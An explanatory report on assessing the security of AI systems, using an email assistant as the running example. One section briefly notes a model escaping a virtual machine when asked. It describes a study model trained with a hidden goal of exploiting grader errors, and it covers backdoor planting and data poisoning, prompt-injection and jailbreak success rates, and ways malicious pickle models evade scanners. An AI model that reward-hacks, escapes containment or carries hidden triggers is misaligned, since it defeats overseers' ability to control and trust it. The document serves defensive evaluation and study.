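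Real attackers read the refusal, change their approach and try again, so each attempt depends on what they learned from the previous ones. This breaks the independence assumption, usually in the attacker's favour. The simple formula can therefore understate what repeated attempts achieve, although differences between tasks can make it overstate this.

An adaptive attack, one designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence, also undermines the conclusion from a perfect score. Let *A* be all the attacks that are possible for the stated attacker, and *T* the ones that the testers tried. Then:

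highest success rate in *T* ≤ highest success rate in *A*

Apart from sampling and judging errors, a test therefore shows only the minimum an attacker can achieve. Further tests can raise this minimum but never lower it. The 1% limit after 300 failures applies only to further attacks of the kind tested, and an attacker can use another kind.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes two tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code has a mode in which an automatic safety check replaces requests for the user's permission. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test how well this mode resists prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, then designed an attack for Claude Code that succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number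 of attempts.

If the firm's 720 runs had been independent, they would have ruled out rates above about 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario probably have similar outcomes, so the evidence is closer to 72 independent trials, which would rule out only rates above 4%. Both limits are far below 60% because the firm's scenarios did not include Rehberger's attack. The result was valid for those scenarios, but a buyer would have been badly mistaken to treat it as a measure of the product's security.

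Larger studies of jailbreaks also find that adaptation matters. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports automated attacks on three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five AI reviewers agreed. All three models resisted most attacks. The successes came mainly from attacks that revised themselves after a refusal. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, so a test limited to them would have found almost no successful attacks.

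Developers have started to automate the adaptive attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) announced a model trained to find weaknesses in OpenAI's other models. OpenAI trained it because human red teaming does not scale and its latest models had already saturated common robustness tests, scoring so well that the tests no longer distinguished between leading models. A strong automated attacker raises the minimum that a test can establish. But if a developer also trains its models against that attacker, good results may partly reflect familiarity with it, so an assessor would want to use a different one.

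### A public contest with 272,000 attempts

Contests are another way to find attacks that a fixed test would miss. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one run by the security company Gray Swan with support from AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute. In it, 464 people competed for shares of $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models. Of their 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded.

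Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task and let the contestant control one piece of the data the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. The attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, the attack also failed if the agent's final reply revealed it to the user. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on each criterion, with more than 7 required on every one. The organisers chose this threshold based on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

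Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates depend on which attempts are counted and how success is defined. Contestants could try an attack, see the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. Successes made up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submitted ones. Success also required the agent's reply to deceive the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met this requirement, which gives the 8.5% rate. A company worried about leaked documents would care more about the 16%, since a leak does damage even if the user notices.

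Counting by goal changes the results most. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but contestants achieved 13 of the 37 harmful goals included in the results, or 35%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they achieved all 37. A buyer would probably react differently to 0.5% than to 35%, though both figures describe Claude Opus 4.5 in the same contest.

Dziemian and colleagues advise against reading the rates as measures of security in real use, because contestants divided their effort unevenly between models and scenarios. The ranking of models is more reliable, because the organisers hid the models' names, most models faced a similar number of attackers (130 to 160), and the order stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also suggests that such comparisons can help users choose between models.

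The published confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they account only for chance variation between independent attempts. For agents that use tools, the success rate was 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. But contestants often reused one approach many times, and such repeated attempts provide less information than the same number of independent ones. One person's nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

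Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, since contestants knew more than most real attackers would. They could see the whole conversation and the exact action the agent had to take. This knowledge gave them an advantage, but the rates are not a true maximum. A more skilled team, or one with better automated tools, might have done better under the same rules, and real attackers can continue over several turns.

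After the contest, the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, while attacks that had worked on the much weaker Qwen3 VL never succeeded on Opus 4.5. Testing a strong model with attacks developed on a weak one may therefore give a misleadingly low success rate. Configuration also affected the results. Attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 30% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 35% when it did not. Such reasoning was switched off for most models during the contest.

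### Figures from system cards

When AI companies release a model, they often publish a system card, a report on their tests of it. VentureBeat summarised the prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reported figures that OpenAI published for its model in October.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Reported result |
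|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted programming environment, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% of attacks succeed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% succeed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% succeed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% succeed |
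| GPT-6 Sol | Direct prompt injection | Not given | 99.99% robustness |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect prompt injection | Not given | 97.13% robustness |

The success rate of prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 ranges from 0% to 78.6%, depending on the setting and the number of attempts. Saying that the model "resists prompt injection" is therefore meaningless without specifying both. Safeguards reduced the success rate for 200 attempts by about a quarter, but attackers still succeeded more than half the time.

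The OpenAI figures measure resistance, so a higher number is better. If GPT-6 Sol's 97.13% means that 2.87% of single attempts succeed, that rate is about a sixth of the 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, but the two can't be meaningfully compared because the companies tested different tasks with different attacks. Resistance of 97.13% also offers less protection against repeated attempts than it may suggest. If each attempt independently had a 2.87% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts.

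Some system cards report a model's rank. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external test of indirect prompt injection. In June, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 achieved the best result to date on a Gray Swan test. A rank shows progress but doesn't show a buyer how often attacks still succeed, and ranking first means less once a test is nearly saturated. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, and most customers use Fable 5.1, so the result published for Mythos 5.1 may not apply to the system they have.

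### What the international guidance covers

Governments have begun to agree on how evaluators should test models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members, including the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2026 it completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which is meant for independent evaluators.

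Much of its advice would prevent the mistakes described above. Evaluators should decide why they are testing, define what they want to measure before they start, and inspect the test questions by hand where possible. They should use the same scoring rules and judges when they compare models. If software does the scoring, they should check its scores against human judgements on a representative sample. They should also consider whether a model saw the test during training, which could inflate its score.

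However, the document mainly covers tests of what models can do and leaves out red teaming, tests of agents and the interpretation of results, all of which an assessment of the email assistant would involve. The UK AI Security Institute's announcement of the document, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), suggests that agents will get particular attention in the network's next guidance. It also mentions a Canadian paper that recommends being open about test methods but keeping details of jailbreaks confidential. Attacks stay useful for longer if they are kept confidential, but outsiders then cannot check how good they were.

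NAAIMES does address a problem that security testers share. A prompt that suits one model may work badly on another, so an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may need to adapt the prompts to it. The same applies to attacks, as CAISI's 11% and 81% show. But tailoring attacks means testing each model differently, while using the same attacks on all models may miss the worst weaknesses of each.

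Evaluators can give attackers the same goals, resources and rules for every model and let them choose their own attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, takes a related approach. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. A price is easier to relate to a real attacker than a percentage, but it too reflects only the cheapest attack that one team found.

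### Certified robustness

Testing by attack cannot establish the most that an attacker could achieve, but a proof sometimes can, by showing that no change to an input up to a stated size will alter the model's output. Researchers call this certified robustness. It holds up to that size regardless of the attacker's skill, because it covers even changes that nobody has thought of.

One type of proof uses a limit on how fast the model's scores can change as its input changes. Suppose an image classifier gives a picture a score of 0.8 for "stop sign" and 0.2 for "speed limit", and it has been proved that changing the picture by a distance *d* moves each score by at most 10*d*. For any change smaller than 0.03, the "stop sign" score stays above 0.5 and the "speed limit" score stays below it, so the answer cannot change. The factor of 10 is called a Lipschitz constant. ETSI's *Securing Artificial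 Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024) lists it among the measures that could help testers decide when to stop testing. For large networks, the provable limit is often so loose that the guaranteed distance is too small to be useful.

Randomised smoothing works on larger models because it treats them as a black box. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and returns the label the classifier gives most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label appears with probability *p* greater than one half, no change to the picture shorter than σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the guaranteed distance is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. Testers have to estimate *p* from a sample of noisy copies, so there is a small chance that the guarantee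 is wrong.

A distance of 0.58 is a small change. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so a distance of 0.58 spread evenly over them changes each by about 1% of the full range. A sticker on a real stop sign can change many pixels by far more than that, in which case the proof would not apply.

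The scope of a certificate is narrow in other ways. A vendor can report how many test pictures earned a certificate but cannot promise anything about a new picture until the system has processed it. One that covers a certain type of change may be useless against another, such as a slight rotation. A certificate also does not show that the original answer was right. ETSI cites work by Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, who altered pictures so that certified classifiers gave the wrong label and issued a certificate for it.

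For the email assistant, the main difficulty is that a small change has no useful definition. Adding the word "not" barely alters a sentence's text but reverses its meaning. More importantly, a stranger can write anything to the assistant. Developers could perhaps prove that swapping a few words for synonyms in a harmless email never changes the assistant's behaviour, but an attacker doesn't have to stay within that limit. Proofs about the code around the model, for example that no document leaves without approval, are more useful here because they hold whatever the email contains.

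### Coverage measures for neural networks

Since testers can't try every input, they need some way to judge whether they have tested enough. Software testers use coverage, for example the share of a program's lines that ran at least once during the tests. High coverage does not prove that a program is correct, but a line that never ran is a line that nobody has tested. For trained models, researchers have proposed equivalents based on neurons, the small computing units that make up the network. ETSI describes several of them:

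- Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeded a chosen threshold for at least one test input.
- *k*-multisection coverage divides the range of values that each neuron produced during training into *k* sections and counts how many of them the tests reached.
- Boundary coverage counts how often the tests pushed neurons outside that range.
- Top-*k* coverage counts the neurons that were among the *k* most active in their layer for at least one input.
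- Surprise adequacy measures how much the pattern of activity for a test input differs from the patterns seen in training.

If a network has 1,000 neurons and a set of test pictures activates 900 of them, the set's neuron coverage is 90%. A laboratory could easily write this figure into a standard as a condition for ending a test. The figure would also be objective, since two laboratories using the same model, inputs and activation threshold would get the same result.

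Neuron coverage is a doubtful measure of security. A neuron usually contributes to many different outputs, and a model's mistakes depend on how thousands of neurons act together. A few hundred ordinary pictures might activate nearly every neuron without including any adversarial examples. A test could also reach 100% neuron coverage and still miss the backdoor in the face recognition system. The finer measures count more patterns of activity, but there are too many possible combinations for any test to cover a meaningful share.

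ETSI cites a 2019 study by Dong and colleagues, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. If this finding holds generally, a developer could raise a model's coverage figure by adding harmless test inputs without learning anything about its resistance to attack. An evaluator can still treat low coverage as a warning that the test inputs were too similar, and can use coverage measures to generate more varied ones. But a coverage threshold would be a poor acceptance criterion, because a model could meet it without being tested against a competent attack.

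## Examining the code and the model files

Auditors learn little about a trained model from coverage, but coverage is still useful for the code that loads the model and serves its answers, because that code is ordinary software. For the email assistant, that code includes the training framework, the serving software (also called an inference server) and the agent software that connects the model to the mailbox. Auditors can read this code, run it and trace a fault to a specific line. They also have to examine the model file, which many customers treat as plain data even though some formats let it run a program.

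### What code auditors can find

Auditors usually combine four methods. They read the code by hand, concentrating on the parts that handle data from untrusted sources. They run static analysis tools, which search the code for suspicious patterns without executing it. They fuzz the program by feeding it large numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. They also check its dependencies, the outside packages it relies on, for known flaws.

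Static analysis is well suited to finding mistakes that have a recognisable form. For example, a flaw in vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, became public in June 2026. The programmers had written a security check as an "assert" statement, which Python skips when it runs in optimised mode. Common analysis tools warn about such statements.

Dependency checks that search only for known flaws can miss malicious packages. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes an incident from late 2022 involving PyTorch, the leading framework for developing models. An attacker uploaded a malicious package to Python's public index under the same name as a genuine PyTorch component. Python's installer selected the attacker's version, which collected usernames, network addresses and files from users' home directories. Nobody had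 yet reported the package, so a search for known flaws would have missed it. Comparing its fingerprint with that of the genuine file would have exposed it.

### A published audit of an AI library

Safetensors is a format for storing model weights, with a library that reads and writes it. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public collection of models, developed it as a safer alternative to older formats. In March 2023, the research group EleutherAI hired the security company Trail of Bits to review the library.

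In *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) identify the exact version they examined and the questions they asked. These included whether an attacker could use the library to run code on someone else's machine, and whether the format was specified well enough for different programs to read a file the same way. Two consultants spent a week on the review. They read the source code, ran nine analysis tools, and wrote tests to check that saving a model and loading it again returned the same data.

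They reported ten findings: three of medium severity, three low, three informational and one whose severity they could not determine. Nine of the ten concerned input validation. In the most notable one, the library did not verify that the file's header accounted for all the data after it. An attacker could therefore build a file that was valid in two formats, and two programs could load different models from it. This matters to an assessor because a laboratory might test one model while the customer runs the other.

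The auditors also found that a malicious file could run code when the conversion tool changed older PyTorch files to safetensors, the format meant to remove that risk. They found too few tests with hostile inputs, and rated the library's data handling "Weak" and its memory safety "Strong".

The clients published the results in EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. That conclusion is fair if "safe" means safer than the alternatives, but the audit does not support a stronger claim. Dahlgren and colleagues warn that such projects have fixed time limits and that nobody should treat their findings as a complete list of flaws. They also had no acceptance criterion, so there was no rule for deciding whether safetensors could be called safe with three medium-severity findings.

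### Cheaper discovery, slower repair

AI has since made this kind of work much faster. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme with OpenAI to find and repair flaws in important open-source software. Given only the goal of finding remotely exploitable bugs in a heavily reviewed C library, the model GPT-5.5-Cyber built a complete fuzzing set-up in under a day. Trail of Bits estimated that one of its specialists would have needed two to three weeks.

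Confirming and fixing the bugs now takes most of the effort. According to the programme's undated running totals, Trail of Bits has reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases, and the projects have accepted patches for 472 of them, or 23%. Models also tend to rate every bug as critical unless given guidance. The best remedy was project-specific documentation of threats and severity criteria. A security target contains similar information, so vendors who write one may also get more useful automated audits.

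These tools reduce the value of older audits. One maintainer in the programme reported nine new vulnerabilities in four days, in a project that had a security audit the year before. Testimonials on the programme's own website are not a neutral sample, but anyone relying on a clean report from 2023 should at least consider what a current model would find in the same code.

Trail of Bits has also applied the method to OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. Researchers and users have filed at least 470 security advisories against OpenClaw. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written news summary from September, reports that Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, of which two were high severity, 16 medium and six low. OpenClaw's developers have fixed all the issues that required action.

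Several of the flaws involved permissions. OpenClaw sometimes lost track of them in requests with several steps, or checked permission for one resource at the start and later acted on another. The email assistant could have the same problem if an employee lost access to a folder during a long task. An auditor can find and fix these flaws without knowing anything about the model.

### Serious flaws in serving software

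An inference server is an attractive target because it handles every request and holds the weights in memory. Recent flaws in vLLM, one such server, are mostly of kinds security specialists have known for decades. A 2026 advisory listed by NixOS, a Linux distribution, describes one that let people use the model without the required key. It affected versions from 0.3.0 until it was fixed in 0.22.0, and has a CVSS severity score of 9.1 out of 10. The flaw involved a web component that vLLM is built on, so an auditor who read only vLLM's own code could easily have missed it.

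A flaw in vLLM from November 2025 was more specific to AI. Operators can forbid vLLM to run code that comes with a model. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in vLLM* (2025) reports that one part of vLLM ignored this setting, so a model's configuration file could make it fetch and run code from elsewhere. Storing the weights in a safe format would not have prevented this, because the configuration file is separate from the weights.

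Some weaknesses are documented design choices. Large models run on several machines, and vLLM's *Security* page warns that traffic between those machines is insecure by default and that operators must put the machines on an isolated network. In a Common Criteria evaluation, the isolated network would be an assumption in the security target, and each customer would have to ensure it.

### Why loading a model can run a program

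Python programmers have long saved models in a format called pickle. A pickle file stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it, which the loader carries out. Some of these instructions can call almost any function on the computer, which lets developers save nearly any object but also lets attackers run their own code as soon as somebody opens the file. The model may still work perfectly afterwards, so the victim has no reason to suspect an attack.

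In early 2024, as Smith and Ingram recount, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face that exploited this weakness. Attackers have used such files to steal passwords and take remote control of victims' machines.

Safetensors avoids the problem by storing only the weights and a header that describes them. The loader reads numbers into memory and has no instruction for calling a function. GGUF, another popular format, has no known dangerous operations either.

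The older pickle format is still common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them still contained a pickle file, and people downloaded repositories that offered only pickle more than 400 million times a month. Developers often keep the old file beside the new one for compatibility. Others adapt a model released in safetensors and publish the result with an extra pickle file that records their training settings.

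Compatibility also weakens other protections. Keras, another framework, has a safe loading mode, but Smith and Ingram note that it still loads files from older versions with the old, vulnerable code. An attacker can get around the safe mode by supplying such a file.

PyTorch now uses a restricted loader by default, which permits only functions on a fixed list. In a sample of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% contained a model that the loader blocked. Some libraries therefore switch the restriction off for their users. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in vLLM* (2026) lists a vulnerability in the loader, numbered in 2025, that let a malicious model run code even with the restriction on.

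### How well model scanners work

Hugging Face and many other companies run scanners that search model files for malicious code. Most static scanners compare the functions a file calls with a list of forbidden ones. Dynamic scanners load the file in an isolated environment and monitor what it does. Restricted loaders can also be judged by which files they block, though they are not strictly scanners.

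Kellas and colleagues tested such tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) created 3,000 malicious files by adding new attacks to popular models and compared them with 3,000 harmless ones. A dash in the table means that the study did not test the tool.

| Tool | Type | Malicious files caught, Kellas and colleagues | Harmless files blocked, Kellas and colleagues | Malicious files caught, Pradhan and colleagues | Harmless files blocked, Pradhan and colleagues |
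|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static scanner | 75 of 84 | 16 of 252 | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| PickleScan | Static scanner | – | – | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| Fickling | Static scanner | – | – | 3,000 of 3,000 | 2,834 of 3,000 |
| ModelTracer | Dynamic scanner | 44 of 84 | 0 of 252 | 2,681 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Loader | 84 of 84 | 95 of 252 | 2,039 of 3,000 | 54 of 3,000 |
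| PickleBall | Loader | 84 of 84 | 51 of 252 | – | – |

ModelScan caught 89% of the malicious files in one study and none in the other. Pradhan and colleagues found that ModelScan and PickleScan each caught 84 of the 85 malicious models in an older collection. Both tools recognise known attacks and miss new ones, so a vendor's advertised 99% detection rate may apply only to older attacks. Similarly, CAISI's tests of agents with known attacks badly understated what new attacks could do.

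The 3,000 files also amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent tests, because they come from only three techniques and a small set of malicious programs. The restricted loader caught every file made with two of the techniques but only 39 of the 1,000 made with the third. Its overall score of 68% therefore depends heavily on the share of files made with each technique.

False alarms also depend on which models are tested. All 95 harmless models that the restricted loader blocked in the earlier study came from four libraries whose models need functions outside the loader's allowed list. A company that uses none of those libraries might rarely have a harmless model blocked.

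Fickling flagged every malicious file, but also 94% of the harmless ones. If one upload in a thousand were malicious, it would flag about 944 harmless files for each malicious one, and reviewers would soon stop reading its warnings.

Scanners can fail in cruder ways. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) tested four of them, including two that Hugging Face uses, with nine files designed to exploit errors in the scanners. Seven got past all four. Pradhan and colleagues also uploaded examples to Hugging Face, where one of their three techniques evaded all five of the site's scanners.

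PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues developed, analyses the source code of the library that produced a model, works out which functions a genuine model of that kind needs, and blocks the rest. It loaded 79.8% of the harmless models, against 62.3% for PyTorch's loader. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might still combine permitted functions into something harmful.

Assessment would be simpler if products accepted no format that can run code. A laboratory can check this in minutes, and can pass or fail a product on the claim that it "accepts only safetensors, and no program code from the model's repository". Where a customer needs pickle files, the assessor would have to examine the loader, the scanner and the isolation around both. Isolation can also fail. Trail of Bits reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, when asked to escape from a virtual machine of the kind used to contain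 agents, did so three times.

### What a signature proves

If the email assistant's supplier publishes its weights in safetensors, the company still needs to check that the file it downloaded is the one the supplier released. It can do this with model signing. The supplier computes a fingerprint of every file in the release, puts the fingerprints in a list and signs the list with a secret key. The company recomputes the fingerprints and checks the signature with the supplier's public key. The check fails if even one byte has changed.

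Model-signing tools are recent. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of its tool in April 2025. Smith and Ingram recommend signatures or fingerprints for every model an organisation takes from outside. Such a check would have stopped the fake PyTorch component.

A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed exactly these files. It doesn't show that the publisher is honest, that no one has stolen the key, or that the training data was clean. A model poisoned before it was signed will still have a valid signature.

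The check also has to cover the files that the server actually loads. A flaw in vLLM that became public in June 2026 could let a server load code and weights from one version of a model even though its operator had fixed it to another. The operator might have verified the right files and then run different ones. Hardware attestation could narrow this gap if it covered the weights as well as the software.

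### What an AI bill of materials proves

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, so a company can quickly check whether it uses a library with a newly discovered flaw. An AI bill of materials also lists the model, the earlier model it was adapted from, the datasets and the training software. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main standard formats for such lists, both have fields for models and datasets.

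The list is mainly useful after an incident. If researchers discover that somebody has tampered with a public dataset, the email assistant's owner can look up whether the model was trained on it. Without the list, the owner would have to ask the supplier, who might have to ask another supplier.

But the supplier writes the list, and the customer can confirm only parts of it. The customer can use fingerprints to check that the installed library is the one named. There is no comparable test for training data, because the finished weights contain no readable record of the documents used to train them. A supplier who leaves out a dataset, deliberately or by mistake, would probably not be caught. Signing the list shows who made the statements, which helps if they turn out to be false, but does not show whether they are true.

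Even a complete and truthful entry may be too coarse to reveal tampering. An entry such as "Public web pages collected up to March 2026" gives the owner the source of the data, but an attacker may have written a few hundred of those pages.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch to test whether an attacker must control some percentage of a model's training data, as people once assumed. For a large model, that would mean an impractical number of documents. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

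The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The backdoor did not work reliably with 100 documents, but it worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

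The backdoor in the experiment produced gibberish, which is easy to teach and easy to notice. A backdoor that made the email assistant leak documents might need more examples. The models were also much smaller than today's leading ones, and the result does not establish that such a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Still, the result means that inspectors can't assume scale protects a model, and it changes what they should look for.

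### Searching for a backdoor with the training data

An inspector who has the training data can look for the poisoned documents directly, but is unlikely to find any by reading a random sample. The largest model in the experiment was trained on about 260 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. If documents average 1,000 tokens, that makes 260 million documents, and someone who reads 10,000 of them at random has about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

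Software can search all the text for odd phrases or near-identical documents. It would probably have found the documents in this experiment, because they contained a fixed phrase followed by nonsense. An attacker who wrote 250 different, plausible documents would be harder to catch. The inspector also has to trust that the data handed over is the data the developer used.

Even so, this kind of access seems to help a great deal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden goal of exploiting known errors in the system that graded its answers. Four teams who did not know the goal then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data discovered the goal, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. A hidden goal differs from a backdoor in that it needs no trigger,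 and four teams working on one model are a small sample. Still, this is one of the few experiments that directly compare different levels of access.

### Searching with only the weights

Buyers of open models usually receive the weights without the training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft for this case. It uses two observations about language models with backdoors. Such models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the right prompts can make them repeat parts of these examples. Their internal activity and answers also change in a characteristic way when the trigger is present. The scanner extracts candidate phrases from the model and then tests which of them cause that change.

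The scanner does not need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour beforehand, and it recovered working triggers from a range of models with up to 14 billion weights. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so a backdoor that made a programming assistant write different subtly insecure code each time would be harder to find. The researchers also planted the backdoors themselves, or used known kinds, whereas a real attacker could test a model against the published scanner before releasing it. A detected trigger is strong evidence of a backdoor because the inspector can show it working. A scan that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, for the same reason that a failed attack is.

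Companies often compress a model by reducing the precision of its weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Smith and Ingram cite research in which this compression activated harmful behaviour that was dormant in the full model. The inspector therefore has to scan the compressed version the company runs as well as the version the developer published.

### Searching with only queries

A customer of a hosted service can usually only send requests. To find a backdoor, the customer has to send the input that triggers it, and attackers can choose a trigger that nobody would type by accident. There are about 95 million billion strings of twelve lower-case letters, and trying them all at a million requests per second would take roughly 3,000 years.

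An inspector can do better than guessing if the backdoor also responds to inputs that nearly match its trigger, or if the model repeats its training examples. But neither is guaranteed, and for some backdoors there is a proof that queries are useless.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that when a customer pays somebody else to train a classifier, such as one that approves or rejects loans, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no inspector with realistic computing power can detect. The paper gives two constructions, which make different assumptions about what the inspector can see.

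The first works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, the same tool that protects a model file. The trainer adds a hidden check to the original classifier *f*:

- If the small details of the input *x* contain a valid signature, the backdoored classifier gives the answer that the trainer wants.
- Otherwise, it gives the usual answer, *f*(*x*).

Only the trainer has the secret key needed to turn a rejected application into an approved one by changing a few insignificant digits. To find a single input on which the backdoored and honest classifiers differ, an inspector with query access would have to forge a signature. If forging signatures is infeasible, an assumption behind most internet security, then so is finding such an input. Testing the backdoored classifier on a million applications would show the same accuracy as the honest version. Someone who reads the whole program can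 find the backdoor, because the signature check is part of the code.

The second construction withstands that inspector too, but only for certain simple kinds of model. One kind uses a method called random Fourier features, in which the trainer draws many random numbers at the start and then learns how to combine the resulting measurements. A dishonest trainer draws the numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern and otherwise follows the method exactly. Even with the complete model and all the training data, the inspector cannot tell the patterned numbers from honestly drawn ones without solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. Searching the training data would not help, because the trainer has not tampered with it.

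This result is strong but easy to overstate. It rests on unproven assumptions that certain problems are hard to solve, though much of cryptography relies on similar ones. The version that defeats an inspector with full access does not cover large language models trained in the usual way. It also assumes an attacker who controls the training, a much stronger position than slipping 250 documents onto the web. The result shows only that some backdoors are undetectable, and Microsoft's scanner evidently finds others.

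It may still be possible to disable a backdoor that cannot be detected. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss adding random noise to each input and combining the answers, as in randomised smoothing. The noise destroys the fine details that would trigger a backdoor, so the method can be used without knowing whether one exists. It suits a classifier with numerical inputs better than an assistant that reads email.

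The theorem mainly limits the claims that an assessor can accept. Even with unlimited access to a finished model, a laboratory could not always confirm that it contains no backdoor. The laboratory could confirm that a named scanner found no trigger in an identified file, or that the developer had kept verifiable records of the data and random numbers used in training. Requiring an employee to approve the email assistant's outgoing documents would help even if nobody ever found the trigger.

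## Examining the hardware

Scanning and signing a model file protects it only until a server loads it. The weights then sit in an accelerator's memory, where someone who controls the machine may be able to copy or change them. Employees' emails pass through the same memory. An assessor of the email assistant therefore also has to examine the machine, which contains much more than one chip.

| Part | Why it matters for the email assistant | What the assessor examines |
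|---|---|---|
| Accelerator and its memory | Holds the weights, emails and answers while the model runs | Whether the chip encrypts and erases its memory, and whether another program can corrupt it |
| Firmware and drivers | Start the accelerator and send it work | Versions, signatures, known flaws, and who can install an older version |
| Links between chips | Carry weights and intermediate results | Whether the links encrypt data, and who else uses them |
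| Management controller | A small separate computer through which operators restart the server or replace its firmware remotely | Who can log in, and what firmware they can install |
| Separation between customers | Another company's program may run on the same accelerator | Which memory, counters and drivers the customers still share |

The assessor also has to state who the attacker is. Banerjee and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attacker by their access: a remote user, an administrator, someone who can observe or compete for the same hardware, and someone who can touch the machine. Vendors often exclude the last kind.

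### Why accelerators are hard to examine

Confidential computing isolates data while a machine processes it, so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines how NVIDIA does this on the H100, a common data centre accelerator. The team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, worked without NVIDIA's internal documents. Most of the relevant software was closed, and the patents, though more detailed than the white papers, were too vague to establish how the chip works. The team had to intercept messages between the open and closed parts and infer the rest.

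In one test, the team read about 4.2 million positions in the address range through which the host computer controls the accelerator. With confidential computing on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA does not publish what these positions mean, so the team could not tell whether those 1,042 were dangerous. A laboratory with the design documents could probably find out quickly.

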